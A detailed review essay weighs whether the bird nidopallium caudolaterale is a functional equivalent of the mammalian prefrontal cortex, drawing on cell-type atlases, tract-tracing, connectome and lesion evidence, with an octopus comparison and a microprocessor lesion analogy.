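Zaremba and colleagues built the broadest atlas, with 91,829 cells from the adult chicken pallium and 142,429 from eight stages of development. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a clear match in the mouse under three methods of comparison. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found the same pattern with fewer cells. None of their four groups of inhibitory neurons came mainly from one species, whereas four of their six excitatory groups did.

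The proportions of inhibitory types have changed, however. About 6% of the chicken's inhibitory neurons resemble those that arise in the caudal ganglionic eminence, an embryonic zone that supplies many inhibitory neurons to the mammalian pallium. Another type, which mice have in a small nucleus of the amygdala, is common throughout the chicken pallium. These matches are not evidence for either Karten's or Puelles's account of the DVR, because most inhibitory neurons arise below the pallium and migrate into it.

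Excitatory neurons arise within the pallium, so they are more informative. Those of the hippocampal region are largely conserved. Chickens have counterparts of the dentate gyrus and of at least one other division of the mammalian hippocampus, in matching positions. Elsewhere most excitatory types have diverged. In embryos, the lineage that forms the nidopallium resembles the mammalian amygdala, piriform cortex and entorhinal cortex (an area next to the hippocampus), but most of this resemblance is gone in adults. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the nidopallium is homologous to these regions as a whole or to some of them, but that its cell types have changed substantially.

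They also found that adult neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium are very similar, with several types practically indistinguishable. They could find no reliable difference between matching types in which parts of the DNA were accessible, although the method detected thousands of differences between cell types overall. In the embryo, however, the two regions form separate lineages, which become more alike during development. Earlier tracing had found no cell migration between the regions. They suspect that sensory input soon after hatching completes the convergence.

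Another group, studying adult zebra finches, had interpreted the similarity between neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium as a sign that both arise from one continuous embryonic region. The data from chicken embryos are evidence against this. If Zaremba and colleagues are right, neurons with different embryonic origins can acquire nearly identical gene expression profiles within one brain. Similar adult neurons in birds and mammals would then be weaker evidence of a common ancestral cell type, and Puelles's sectors would not determine a neuron's eventual type.

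### The resemblances still in dispute

Hecker and colleagues compared regulatory DNA from mice, humans and 15-day-old chickens. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cell types when proteins bind to combinations of short sequences within them. The team trained separate neural networks for each species to recognize cell types from these sequences alone, then tested whether a network trained on one species recognized the equivalent cells of another.

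The networks clearly matched non-neuronal cells and inhibitory neurons. The matches for excitatory neurons were many-to-many and fitted neither rival account. The networks linked one group of chicken neurons, found in the nidopallium and hyperpallium, to layers 2 and 3 of the neocortex and to the piriform cortex. Neurons in the entopallium had a weaker link to layer 4. When the team put a chicken enhancer from the first group into mice, it switched on a fluorescent protein in the upper layers of the neocortex and in the piriform cortex. An enhancer from the mesopallium produced a faint signal in the deep layers.

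The mouse experiments show that some of the chicken's regulatory code still works in mammalian neurons. This does not establish that the neurons are homologous, because separate cell types could have come to use the same inherited code, which would be deep homology. Hecker and colleagues leave this open, suggesting that the ancestor of amniotes had cells with neocortex-like enhancer codes that later diversified or took on new uses in the two lineages. The available enhancer data also left out the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex, so the networks could not test two of the matches that the claustroamygdalar account favours. When the team compared gene activity instead, the chicken neurons resembled the amygdala as well as the neocortical upper layers and piriform cortex.

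The mesopallium is harder for both accounts to explain. One group of its neurons closely matches the claustrum in mice and the region of the lizard DVR identified as the reptile claustrum, as Puelles would expect. But other mesopallial neurons resemble those in layer 6 of the neocortex, and all three 2025 papers found some version of this resemblance. Their agreement is impressive because they used different methods, although the research groups shared some members.

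Karten's scheme would not predict that mesopallial neurons resemble those in the neocortex's deep layers either. Many layer 6 neurons project to the thalamus, while the mesopallium projects mainly within the forebrain, like layers 2 and 3. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, confirmed in pigeons that the entopallium and part of the mesopallium connect in both directions, and that the projection to the mesopallium is stronger. The mesopallial neurons in this circuit carry SATB2, a protein that also marks the neurons resembling deep layers in the chicken. Thus the bird neurons that most resemble the neocortex's deep layers seem to form an intermediate stage in a visual circuit.

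Zaremba and colleagues called the match a "previously unknown homology" in their 2024 preprint, but in the published abstract (2025) they call the gene profiles only "akin". They had suggested that the mesopallium corresponds to the earliest-born neurons of several mammalian sectors. The birth dates fit this only loosely, because most ventral mesopallium neurons are born in the middle of the chick's neurogenic period.

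### How secure "nonhomologous" is

Both sides agree that the DVR and the neocortex are homologous as pallium. The claim that they are not homologous as regions is fairly secure. It rests on their origin in different embryonic sectors, and the resemblance of the embryonic nidopallium to the mammalian amygdala and piriform cortex supports it. The main uncertainty is in the disputed map of these sectors, since Zaremba and colleagues found that the medial and ventral sectors join at the rear of the bird pallium.

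It is less certain that the circuits are not homologous. Convergent evolution is the better-supported explanation, but the argument for it depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would have kept more of its ancestral pattern of development.

The cell-type evidence is mixed. Most inhibitory types are homologous, but most excitatory types in the nidopallium have no clear neocortical counterpart, and researchers disagree on how to interpret the partial matches. When Quanta Magazine asked whose ideas had come out ahead, Tosches chose Puelles, Güntürkün leaned towards Karten, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick, gecko and mouse study, said that both had been right. A 2026 paper, *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, still describes the rival models as unresolved.

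The NCL as an area can therefore safely be called nonhomologous to the PFC, since it would not be the PFC's homologue on either account. The word is too strong if it means that the NCL's excitatory neurons share no ancestry with any in the neocortex. That claim is false for most of the NCL's inhibitory neurons if they follow the pattern of the pallium as a whole.

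## Connectivity as a criterion

The comparison between the NCL and the PFC began with evidence from lesions and dopamine. If the NCL serves the same function as the PFC, it should also have suitable connections, because an area can use only the information that reaches it and can influence only the areas its fibres reach, directly or through other areas.

### How tract tracing works

Neuroanatomists map connections by tract tracing. They inject a tiny amount of a substance called a tracer into one area of a living animal's brain and wait several days while neurons carry it along their fibres. They then kill the animal and look for the tracer in thin slices of its brain. An anterograde tracer travels from the cell body to the ends of the fibre, so it shows where the injected area sends its output. A retrograde tracer travels the other way and shows where the area's input comes from. Tracers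 can mislead if they leak into neighbouring tissue, or if fibres that only pass through the injection site pick them up.

In primates, information from each sense reaches a primary sensory area of the neocortex and then passes through a series of further areas, each of which has two-way connections with part of the frontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex (PFC) also has two-way connections with the amygdala and sends output to the striatum. It receives input from the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus (MD), and anatomists have long used this input to identify the PFC across mammals. A bird area with matching connections should therefore receive processed information from all the senses, send fibres back to the areas that supply it, receive similar thalamic input, and send output to regions that control movement and motivation.

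### The NCL in pigeons

Kröner and Güntürkün (1999), in *Afferent and Efferent Connections of the Caudolateral Neostriatum in the Pigeon*, looked for this pattern in 57 pigeons. They injected the NCL with part of the cholera toxin, which neurons transport in both directions, to find the areas connected to it. Then they injected those areas to see where in the NCL their fibres ended. They also stained brain slices for an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine, to compare these connections with the dopamine supply that marks out the NCL.

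The NCL had two-way connections with the secondary sensory areas for hearing, body touch, touch from the beak and face, and both of the pigeon's visual pathways. Each secondary area receives information from a primary area and passes it to the NCL. The NCL also had two-way connections with at least two areas that already combine several senses. All these connections lay within the zone of densest dopamine supply.

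Fibres from different senses overlapped widely in the NCL, which is why Kröner and Güntürkün call it a "true associative forebrain structure", but those for hearing and beak touch hardly overlapped. Kröner and Güntürkün relate this to an older finding that pigeons struggle to learn to peck a key for food in response to a sound, although they quickly learn to associate the same sound with a mild shock. The link is speculative, but it shows how wiring might explain a specific failure. A study of chicks had found separate zones for vision, hearing and beak touch, so the overlap may differ between species. Overlapping fibres also don't prove that individual neurons combine the senses, which requires recordings.

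The NCL projected mainly to the intermediate arcopallium, which controls movement, and also to the striatum. The front of the NCL projected mainly to the parts of both regions involved in movement, and the rear projected more to their limbic parts, which are involved in emotion and motivation. These limbic parts included the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that also receives input from the PFC in mammals.

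The thalamic input did not match. It came mainly from the nucleus dorsolateralis posterior (DLP) and its surroundings, and Kröner and Güntürkün concluded that the DLP is probably not the avian counterpart of the mammalian mediodorsal nucleus (MD).

### The NCL in crows

In *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, Kersten, Moll and colleagues report the same kind of experiment in three carrion crows. The dopamine stain marks one area at the rear of the pigeon nidopallium but three in songbirds. The researchers injected the dorsal one, partly because its projections to the arcopallium seemed to correspond to those of the pigeon NCL. Some of the agreement between the species therefore results from how they chose the area.

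The rest of the agreement is still informative. The crow NCL received input from secondary but not primary sensory areas, and it sent dense projections to the part of the arcopallium that controls movement. The team also found three features that nobody had reported in pigeons. One was a group of input neurons next to Uva, a thalamic nucleus of the song system. Another was a few arcopallial neurons that each sent fibres to the NCL in both hemispheres. (Kröner and Güntürkün had already found that the arcopallium projects to both sides, but not that single neurons do.)

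The third was a dense group of input neurons in the front half of the hippocampal formation. The mammalian PFC connects directly with the hippocampus, and the NCL had appeared to lack such a connection. In songbirds and owls, this part of the hippocampal formation contains most of the known place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

The evidence for hippocampal input to the crow NCL comes from three hemispheres in two birds. The tracer might have leaked into fibres from the hippocampus that run through a thin layer above the NCL, but the team argues that a leak would have labelled the rear of the hippocampal formation, where they found no labelling. Earlier studies with similar tracers found no such input in pigeons or zebra finches. The difference between species may be real, but it needs confirmation in more birds.

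| Connection | Mammalian PFC | Pigeon NCL | Crow NCL (dorsal area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory input | From areas beyond the primary ones, for all the main senses | From secondary areas, for all senses tested | From secondary areas, for all senses |
| Thalamic input | Mainly MD | Mainly DLP and the nucleus subrotundus | Several dorsal nuclei, the subrotundus and cells near Uva |
| Hippocampus | Direct connection | None found | Direct input, but no output found |
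| Striatum | Output, including to the accumbens | Output to movement-related and limbic parts | Output, mainly to the front and middle |

Crows have about nine times as many neurons in the nidopallium as pigeons, and the team wondered whether crows' advanced behaviour might also depend on different connections. Apart from these additions, they found that the connections were largely the same in both birds. The difference in ability may depend more on the number of neurons, or on connections too fine for these methods to detect.

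### The pigeon connectome

A connectome is a map of the known connections in a brain or part of one. Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues compiled one for the pigeon from more than four decades of tracing studies in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (2013). They divided the cerebrum into 52 regions and recorded for each ordered pair whether anyone had demonstrated a connection. They found 344 connections, about 13% of those possible.

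To find the most central regions, they calculated each region's betweenness centrality, which measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. The top five were the NCL, two parts of the arcopallium, the parahippocampal area, and a strip of outer pallium called the area corticoidea dorsolateralis. Only these five were also among the top ten for both incoming and outgoing connections, so the team classified them as hubs. The NCL and the two arcopallial hubs also formed a "rich club", a group of highly connected regions with many links to one another. In macaques, most hubs are in the frontal cortex, including several prefrontal and premotor areas.

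The whole network also resembled mammalian ones, although this result depends on the method. A small-world network has many tightly connected groups but short paths between any two regions. When the team compared each network with random ones that kept every region's number of connections, the pigeon's small-world index was 1.40, between cat cortex (1.30) and macaque cortex (1.71). Against simpler random networks, the pigeon's index was only 1.04, barely different from chance. The team also adjusted the network's division into modules by hand, partly to make more anatomical sense. They called the module containing the NCL "prefrontal" because of earlier research on its regions.

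The connectome shows the NCL's position in the network, but it compiles earlier tracing studies, so it is not independent evidence of the NCL's connections. A zero in the matrix means only that nobody had reported a connection. Every region had been the target of at least one tracing study, but researchers have studied some more thoroughly than others, which could exaggerate the centrality of a heavily studied region such as the NCL. The review *Connectomes* describes this connectome as the only one available for a bird, so nobody can yet check whether the same hubs appear in a crow.

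### Layers and columns

The pattern of long-distance connections does not include the wiring within each area. In the mammalian neocortex, fibres between the surface and the deeper layers link neurons into small circuits that process input and produce output. These circuits repeat across the cortex, and anatomists call the repeated unit a canonical circuit. Other fibres run sideways between neighbouring columns.

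Stacho and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, looked for a similar arrangement in birds. They combined local tracing with three-dimensional polarized light imaging, which shows the direction of nerve fibres in a slice of brain. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, the sensory areas of the bird pallium had layers, columns and repeated circuits, with fibres running at right angles to each other as in neocortex. The NCL lacked these features and consisted of clusters of cells. Güntürkün is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent account of the first.

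The equivalence between the NCL and the PFC does not extend to the layout of their local circuits. The parts of the bird pallium whose local architecture most resembles neocortex are sensory areas, so the NCL would be a poor candidate if the comparison depended on local architecture.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün go further and suggest that layers help with sensory processing because sensory input arrives as a spatial map, such as the map of the retina. A flat sheet preserves the map, and stacking several sheets lets specialized circuits analyse edges, brightness or colour at every point. In their view, associative areas don't need this arrangement, so clusters of cells can also carry out the PFC's functions.

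This is plausible, but it assumes that the NCL already has the PFC's role. A sceptic could use the same finding to argue that different local circuits compute different things, and that the two areas only seem to do the same job. The anatomy is consistent with both views. Evidence that the NCL and the PFC perform similar computations would support Maldarelli and Güntürkün's view, but it would have to come from experiments on behaviour or neural activity.

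### The argument from wiring to role

The argument that the NCL's connections make it the functional equivalent of the PFC has roughly these steps:

1. The NCL receives processed information from every sense and can influence movement and motivation.
2. The PFC has the same pattern of connections.
3. An area's role depends on its connections with the rest of the brain.
4. No other area of the bird brain fits the pattern as well.
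5. Therefore the NCL plays the PFC's role in the bird brain.

Tracing studies in pigeons and crows largely agree on the connections of the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), so their description is well supported. The NCL resembles the prefrontal cortex in its sensory inputs and its outputs to the striatum, but not in its thalamic input.

The claim that an area's role depends on its connections could mean that the area needs certain connections to play the role, or that those connections are enough. Only the first, weaker reading is safe, and Kröner and Güntürkün mostly rely on it. They call access to all the senses and influence over motor and limbic structures a "prerequisite" for an analogue of the PFC, and conclude that the NCL "seems well capable" of such a role. On this reading, the NCL's connections show that it could do the PFC's job, but lesion or recording studies are needed to show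 that it does.

Metzger and colleagues proposed a region other than the NCL as the bird PFC, in the front and middle of the chick's nidopallium and mesopallium. This region has a moderate dopamine supply and receives input from the nucleus dorsomedialis anterior (DMA), a thalamic nucleus that might be homologous to MD. Kröner and Güntürkün replied that DMA has some projections unlike those of MD and that nobody had studied its function. But Shanahan and colleagues placed the corresponding pigeon region in the same "prefrontal" group as the NCL, and that region also combines input from all the senses. Connectivity therefore narrows the candidates to a small group but does not clearly identify one.

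### The same wiring can support different computations

A wiring diagram of this kind leaves out most of what determines a computation. The pigeon matrix records only whether a connection exists, not its strength, its timing or whether it excites or inhibits its target. Shanahan and colleagues found that small, highly interconnected patterns of three or four regions are more common in the pigeon than in comparable random networks. They note that such patterns allow more "functional configurations", because a network can use different subsets of its connections at different times. This feature, which the pigeon brain shares with mammalian brains, therefore makes it harder to infer what the brain is doing from its wiring.

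The song system of songbirds is a good test of this criterion because one of its nuclei, HVC, has connections similar to the NCL's but a specialized role. HVC lies in the rear nidopallium, near the NCL. Like the NCL, it receives auditory information and projects to the arcopallium and the striatum. Some of their indirect inputs also correspond, since both areas receive fibres from a part of the middle nidopallium that gets input from the same thalamic nucleus. But HVC controls learned song, and these connections would not justify calling it a general equivalent of the PFC.

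Connectivity can distinguish HVC from the NCL because HVC receives much less varied sensory input, as Kröner and Güntürkün point out. An accurate match therefore requires the full set of connections, not just a few resemblances. But researchers already knew that HVC was a song nucleus when they judged which differences mattered. They would not have such knowledge about an area whose role was unknown.

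### The match depends on homologous landmarks

To say that two areas have the same connections, an anatomist has to identify the structures they connect to. The usual method is to start from a structure that birds and mammals both inherited, such as the eye, and follow the fibres inward. The area that receives visual input from the thalamus is the primary visual area, and the next area along the pathway is the secondary one. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) and the prefrontal cortex (PFC) are not homologous, so comparing their connections depends on identifying homologous structures along these pathways.

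Treating connected regions as landmarks is reasonable where there is separate evidence that they correspond across species. The homology of the striatum, for example, does not rest on its connections alone. The approach is harder to justify for the thalamus, where the result depends on which part of the mammalian thalamus serves as the landmark. DLP has little in common with MD as a whole, because MD receives input from the amygdala and hypothalamus and DLP apparently does not. But the lateral part of MD also lacks input from the amygdala and, like DLP, receives input from the vestibular nuclei (which process balance), the superior colliculus and the reticular formation. In cats and monkeys, this part of MD projects heavily to the dorsolateral PFC, the area most important for tasks with a delay. Kröner and Güntürkün still reject the match, mainly because most DLP neurons respond to touch,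 unlike those in lateral MD.

In crows, Kersten and colleagues found input to the NCL from several dorsal thalamic nuclei, including DMA. If DMA is homologous to MD, crows would have a version of the prefrontal connection that pigeons seemed to lack.

Some landmarks are themselves only functional equivalents. The NCL's output to the arcopallium counts as a match because researchers compare the intermediate arcopallium with premotor cortex, but that comparison needs its own justification. The reasoning can also become circular. Faunes, Francisco Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, describe how researchers matched bird and mammalian pallium because the sensory circuits were similar, after which midbrain and thalamic structures became "homologized by extension". If anatomists then used those structures as landmarks to confirm the match in the pallium,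 they would be counting the same evidence twice.

One way to avoid the problem is to describe the connections without landmarks, for example by saying that an area receives information from all the senses and can influence movement. Such a description would also work for an insect, which has no thalamus. But anatomists would need to know what kind of information each input carries, which usually requires recording from neurons. The description would also be much less specific, so more areas would satisfy it.

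### Connections as evidence of homology

Researchers have often used connections to argue for common ancestry, as Karten did for the DVR and the neocortex. Bruce and Neary used the connections of the reptile forebrain to match the DVR with part of the amygdala instead. Connections have therefore supported rival homologies, and for the NCL they support a claim of convergence.

Faunes and colleagues argue that biologists should give priority to connections when deciding whether large brain structures are homologous. They call this the hodological criterion. Because homologous structures can develop from different embryonic cells and under the control of different genes, they conclude that no single kind of evidence can settle every case, and that biologists should compare a trait at the level that defines it. They hold that a structure made of many neurons is defined by its relations with the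 rest of the nervous system, so neither shared gene expression nor shared cell types can show that two such structures are homologous.

Their criterion directly challenges the usual view of the NCL, because by this standard its resemblance to the PFC would be evidence of homology. But they also use the word "homology" differently. They hold that whether the last common ancestor had a trait matters for explaining a homology but not for establishing one, so a trait that evolved in parallel in two lineages could still count as homologous. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of the word, and they deliberately leave open whether the NCL and the PFC inherited their similar connections from a common ancestor.

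Connectivity is a more useful criterion if it is not required to reveal ancestry. Similar wiring can support a claim of functional equivalence whether the two lineages inherited it or evolved it separately. Shanahan and colleagues think the pigeon connectome contains both cases, with the parahippocampal area resembling its mammalian counterpart because of common descent and the NCL resembling the PFC because of convergence. Both areas qualified as hubs by the same measures, and the team relied on earlier anatomical work to distinguish common descent from convergence.

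## Lesion effects as a criterion

The NCL's connections show that it could perform the PFC's functions. To find out whether it does, researchers damage or silence it and see what the bird can no longer do. Jesper Mogensen and Ivan Divac did this with pigeons in the 1982 study that first proposed the comparison with the PFC.

### What a lesion can show

A lesion experiment compares animals with damage to one brain area with intact animals, or with animals with damage elsewhere. If the first group does worse on a task, the area is necessary for normal performance, at least under the conditions of the test. But the deficit may have little to do with the ability under study. A pigeon might fail a memory task because it can't see the keys or has lost interest in food. Researchers therefore add control tasks that need the same senses and movements, and call a deficit selective if the animal still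 passes them.

A selective deficit can still mislead if the failed task is harder, because hard tasks are more sensitive to damage of any kind. The usual remedy is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, and a second lesion does the reverse, a pattern that difficulty alone can't produce. *Dissociation of spatial and object memory in the hippocampal formation*, a study of Japanese quail, found only half of this pattern. Damage to the hippocampus or to the neighbouring parahippocampal area impaired spatial learning, but only parahippocampal damage impaired object recognition. Since no lesion impaired object recognition alone, the spatial task may have been easier to disrupt.

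Even a double dissociation does not show that an area performs the function the task measures. A pigeon needs its optic nerves to remember a colour for a few seconds, but the optic nerves don't store the colour.

A claim of functional equivalence also needs the deficits to match across species, including what the damage spares. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic provide a good mammalian benchmark. They removed the dorsolateral PFC from both sides of monkeys' brains and tested the animals on finding a reward hidden in one of two places after a delay. The monkeys made errors typical of human infants at delays of 2 to 5 seconds and performed at chance at 10 seconds. Unoperated monkeys and monkeys with parietal lesions succeeded at every delay.

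### Memory over a delay

Mogensen and Divac's pigeons did badly on delayed alternation, in which the animal must switch between two response sites from one trial to the next, after an enforced wait. *The avian ‘prefrontal cortex’ and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2005) cites several later studies that also found deficits on this task after NCL lesions. The birds could still tell visual patterns apart, as mammals with prefrontal damage generally can.

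However, delayed alternation requires an animal to remember its last choice, keep track of places, and turn away from the side that was just rewarded. Diekamp and colleagues removed the spatial part by training pigeons to remember a colour. According to Güntürkün, the birds' performance fell in proportion to the size of the NCL lesion, but they could still make sensory discriminations. This is stronger evidence than the original finding, because a general effect of surgery would be less likely to scale with the amount of NCL tissue lost.

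The colour task still requires the bird to choose a response as well as remember the colour. Lissek and Güntürkün (2004), in *Maintenance in working memory or response selection?*, tried to separate the two. Their pigeons pecked a blue or yellow key and then had to choose the same colour from two side keys. For 16 birds, the first key went dark for 0, 1 or 2 seconds before the choice. For another eight, it stayed lit, so they had nothing to remember. The team then infused the NCL with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, a type of receptor through which neurons excite each other.

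| Correct choices | Last training sessions | After salt solution | After AP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample goes dark | 85.9% | 79.6% | 71.7% |
| Sample stays lit | 95.7% | 91.6% | 81.5% |

The drug impaired both groups, and in the group with a delay it raised errors by about 14 percentage points over training whether the delay was 0, 1 or 2 seconds. Lissek and Güntürkün concluded that these receptors help the bird select a response, not hold the colour in mind. The result shows that failure on a delay task need not be a failure of memory. It doesn't overturn the lesion work, since AP5 leaves much of the NCL's activity intact and 2 seconds is a short delay. (The pigeons were only about 60% correct at 4 and 8 seconds even in training.) Unlike the deficit Diamond and Goldman-Rakic found in monkeys, this one did not depend on the length of the delay. However, the only study Lissek and Güntürkün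 cite that blocked these receptors locally in the PFC of rats found no fall in correct choices on a spatial memory task, so the drug effects in the two areas may be compatible.

### Reversal and go/no-go

In a reversal task, an animal first learns that one of two stimuli brings food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the other. Mammals with prefrontal damage tend to keep choosing the first stimulus. In *Selective deficits in reversal learning after neostriatum caudolaterale lesions in pigeons*, Hartmann and Güntürkün (1998) tested reversal learning in birds with lesions in the NCL, in the neighbouring part of the caudal nidopallium, or in the DLP, the NCL's main thalamic input. They operated on 20 pigeons, of which 16 survived.

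Lesions of the NCL always damage some of the surrounding tissue, so the team used multiple regression, rather than group averages, to estimate how much the damage to each structure contributed to each deficit. They scored each bird's damage to a structure by multiplying the percentages lost in the left and right hemispheres and dividing by 100. A lesion on one side only therefore scored 0, and complete destruction on both sides scored 100.

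Only NCL damage predicted how many sessions a bird needed to learn the reversal, and it accounted for about 57% of the variation. Total lesion volume accounted for almost none. All the birds relearned the original discrimination in their first session after surgery and could still pick grain out of grit, so poor vision did not cause the difficulty with the reversal.

The negative result for the neighbouring nidopallium is much weaker evidence, because no bird lost much of it. The highest lesion score there was 3.64 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for the NCL. Thalamic lesions scored up to 60.1 but had no detectable effect on reversal. This differs from mammals, in which damage to MD, the main thalamic input to the PFC, disrupts reversal. In earlier work, DLP lesions impaired delayed alternation, so the DLP seems to share only some of MD's functions.

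Reversal also depends on parts of the bird pallium other than the NCL. Lesions of the hyperpallium, particularly of the layers that receive visual input from the thalamus, cause similar deficits. If a reversal deficit were enough to identify the equivalent of the PFC, the hyperpallium would qualify too. The same problem arises in mammals, where damage to parts of the temporal lobe can also impair reversal.

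No lesion measurably affected performance on the go/no-go task, in which a bird had to peck at one symbol and withhold pecks at another. Several mammalian species do this badly after prefrontal damage, and Güntürkün had found a slight deficit in pigeons the year before. Hartmann and Güntürkün suggest several explanations. The earlier lesions had extended into an area involved in visual discrimination, so the earlier deficit may have been sensory. The new version of the task also allowed several unrewarded pecks, which might have discouraged mildly impulsive birds. Finally, go/no-go came last, after more than a month and 700 trials of other testing, and the birds may have recovered by then. Any of these could be true, but the case for equivalence would be stronger if the expected deficit had appeared.

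Reversal requires both extinction, in which the animal stops responding to the old stimulus because it is no longer rewarded, and the ability to withhold a response at all. Güntürkün describes an experiment in which pigeons waited during a red light and pecked during a green one, and then pecking at green stopped producing food. With NMDA receptors in the NCL blocked, the birds still waited at red but kept pecking at green. This suggests that the drug impaired extinction and spared inhibition, which would also fit the intact go/no-go performance.

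### Learned sequences

Damage to the PFC disrupts learning and performing sequences of actions in humans and other mammals. Helduser and Güntürkün (2012), in *Neural substrates for serial reaction time tasks in pigeons*, looked for the same effect in birds by temporarily silencing the NCL with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing. The pigeons pecked five keys in a fixed order, with a white dot marking the next key. They slowed down when the dot departed from the usual order, so they must have learned the sequence rather than only followed the dot.

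With the NCL silenced, the birds skipped and repeated keys more often than after an infusion of salt solution, and they abandoned more trials. They still slowed down when the order changed, which suggests that they expected the learned sequence but were worse at carrying it out. The extra errors were few, probably because the dot was always there to guide the birds. An attention problem could also explain the abandoned trials, since prefrontal lesions in rats impair attention in a version of the task without a sequence.

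The team also silenced the NIMl, a region towards the front of the nidopallium that resembles a nucleus songbirds use in learning to sing, and the neighbouring entopallium, a visual area. Silencing the NIMl caused the same kinds of sequence errors as silencing the NCL. Silencing the entopallium caused mainly a visuomotor error, in which the bird pecked a key it passed on the way to the correct one.

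The statistical evidence for a dissociation is weak. Sequence errors rose significantly in the NCL group and not in the entopallium group, but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. With only six birds in each of these groups, an effect can reach significance in one and not the other even when the true effects are similar. Helduser and Güntürkün acknowledge that they cannot reliably separate the effects of the three areas. The NIMl is also as good a candidate as the NCL on this evidence, so the experiment supports a role for the NCL in sequences but doesn't show that this role is specific to the NCL.

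### How the test affects the result

Mogensen, Iversen and Divac (1987), in *Neostriatal lesions impaired rats' delayed alternation performance in a T-maze*, showed that the same lesion can have a large effect or none on formally the same task. They damaged the part of the striatum connected with the PFC in four rats and left three intact. All seven rats learned to alternate between two response keys in a chamber. When they had to alternate between the two arms of a T-maze, the lesioned rats needed 16 to 28 sessions to learn and the intact rats needed 9 to 11.

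The difference seems to come from what the rats could do during the delay. In the chamber, a rat collected its food, walked to the side that would be rewarded next, and stood there until the lights came on, so it did not have to remember the side. When rats changed sides during the wait, they pressed the wrong key. In the maze, rats could not use this strategy because the experimenter lifted them out between trials. The team always tested the rats in the chamber first, and the groups were tiny, but neither problem can easily explain why the deficit appeared only in the second test.

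Lesion effects are harder to compare between species because a pigeon and a monkey can face the same rule in apparatus that lets one of them solve the task without relying on memory. Species may also differ in the strategies they tend to use to do this. A shared deficit is more informative if researchers have watched what the animals do during the delay.

Recovery after a lesion also complicates this criterion. Hartmann and Güntürkün report that the NCL-lesioned pigeons in Mogensen and Divac's work regained full performance on delayed alternation after 255 to 816 trials. Rats and cats with prefrontal lesions have recovered within 700 trials. The NCL is thus necessary for normal performance soon after the damage, but apparently not later. Other tissue may take over its function, or the animal may find another strategy, and behaviour alone often can't distinguish these.

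### Damaged fibres and reversible inactivation

A lesion made with an electric current, like those in the reversal experiment, destroys the nerve fibres running through an area as well as its own neurons, so the deficit may come from two distant regions losing contact with each other. Toxins such as kainic acid kill neurons while mostly sparing the fibres that pass between them. Rats with kainic acid lesions in the striatal region that Mogensen and colleagues studied also do badly on delayed alternation in a T-maze, so cut fibres are unlikely to fully explain the deficit there.

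Temporary inactivation solves some of these problems. Each animal serves as its own control, and it has no time to recover because testing begins within half an hour. Researchers can also train the animal with its brain intact, which separates performing a skill from learning it. Güntürkün describes pigeons choosing between a key that rewarded them after 25 seconds and one that did so after 83 seconds. Normally they shifted towards the faster key as its reward approached. When tetrodotoxin silenced the NCL, they pecked as much as before but no longer timed their choices in this way. Because their pecking rate did not change, a loss of motivation or motor control is an unlikely cause.

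Tetrodotoxin does not solve the problem of passing fibres, since it blocks impulses in them too. AP5 is better because it acts on receptors and does not block passing impulses. The matching and extinction experiments are therefore better evidence that processing within the NCL matters, though only processing that uses NMDA receptors. Both drugs can also spread; in most of the NIMl birds, some tetrodotoxin had reached the entopallium, so the team needed a separate entopallium group. Suddenly silencing one area can disturb healthy areas that receive its input, so a temporary deficit may make the area's normal contribution look larger than it is.

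### The octopus vertical lobe

Lesions have also supported a comparison between much more distantly related animals, that of the octopus vertical lobe, which lies at the top of the brain, with the mammalian hippocampus. Octopuses have no pallium, so the two structures cannot be homologous even in the broad sense in which the NCL and the PFC are.

In the 1950s Brian Boycott and J. Z. Young removed the vertical lobe from octopuses. The animals still moved and attacked crabs normally, but had great difficulty learning to leave a crab alone when attacking it brought an electric shock. Similarly, people with hippocampal damage can still sense and move, but lose much of their ability to form lasting memories.

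Shomrat and colleagues (2008) made the comparison more precise by training octopuses not to attack an object. When they cut the fibres carrying input to the vertical lobe, the animals learned more slowly and remembered poorly the next day. In other octopuses they strongly stimulated these fibres before training, which strengthened the synapses and left them little room to change further. These animals learned faster than normal but also remembered poorly the next day.

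Both treatments impaired long-term memory, as hippocampal damage does. But they had opposite effects on learning during the session, so the vertical lobe also seems to regulate how fast an octopus learns, which is not part of the usual description of the hippocampus. The task also didn't test navigation or memory for places, which hippocampal damage especially impairs in mammals. The experiments support equivalence in storing long-term memories, but much less so in the hippocampus's other roles. Even that role is broad enough to fit other structures, such as the mushroom bodies of insects, which are important for learned associations.

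### Lesions in a system that people understand

Nobody knows the correct description of the NCL or the vertical lobe, so it is hard to check whether lesions lead researchers towards it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesioning on a device that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In a simulation of the chip, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

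Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was needed for some games but not others, and some were needed for only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, the chip seemed to contain some transistors specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders.

The chip contains no transistors dedicated to a single game. Each transistor is part of a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which circuits they need. A fourth game could easily depend on a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but games were the wrong terms for describing what the transistors do. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas calls the gulf between knowing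 that a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how that transistor helps the chip compute "incredibly vast".

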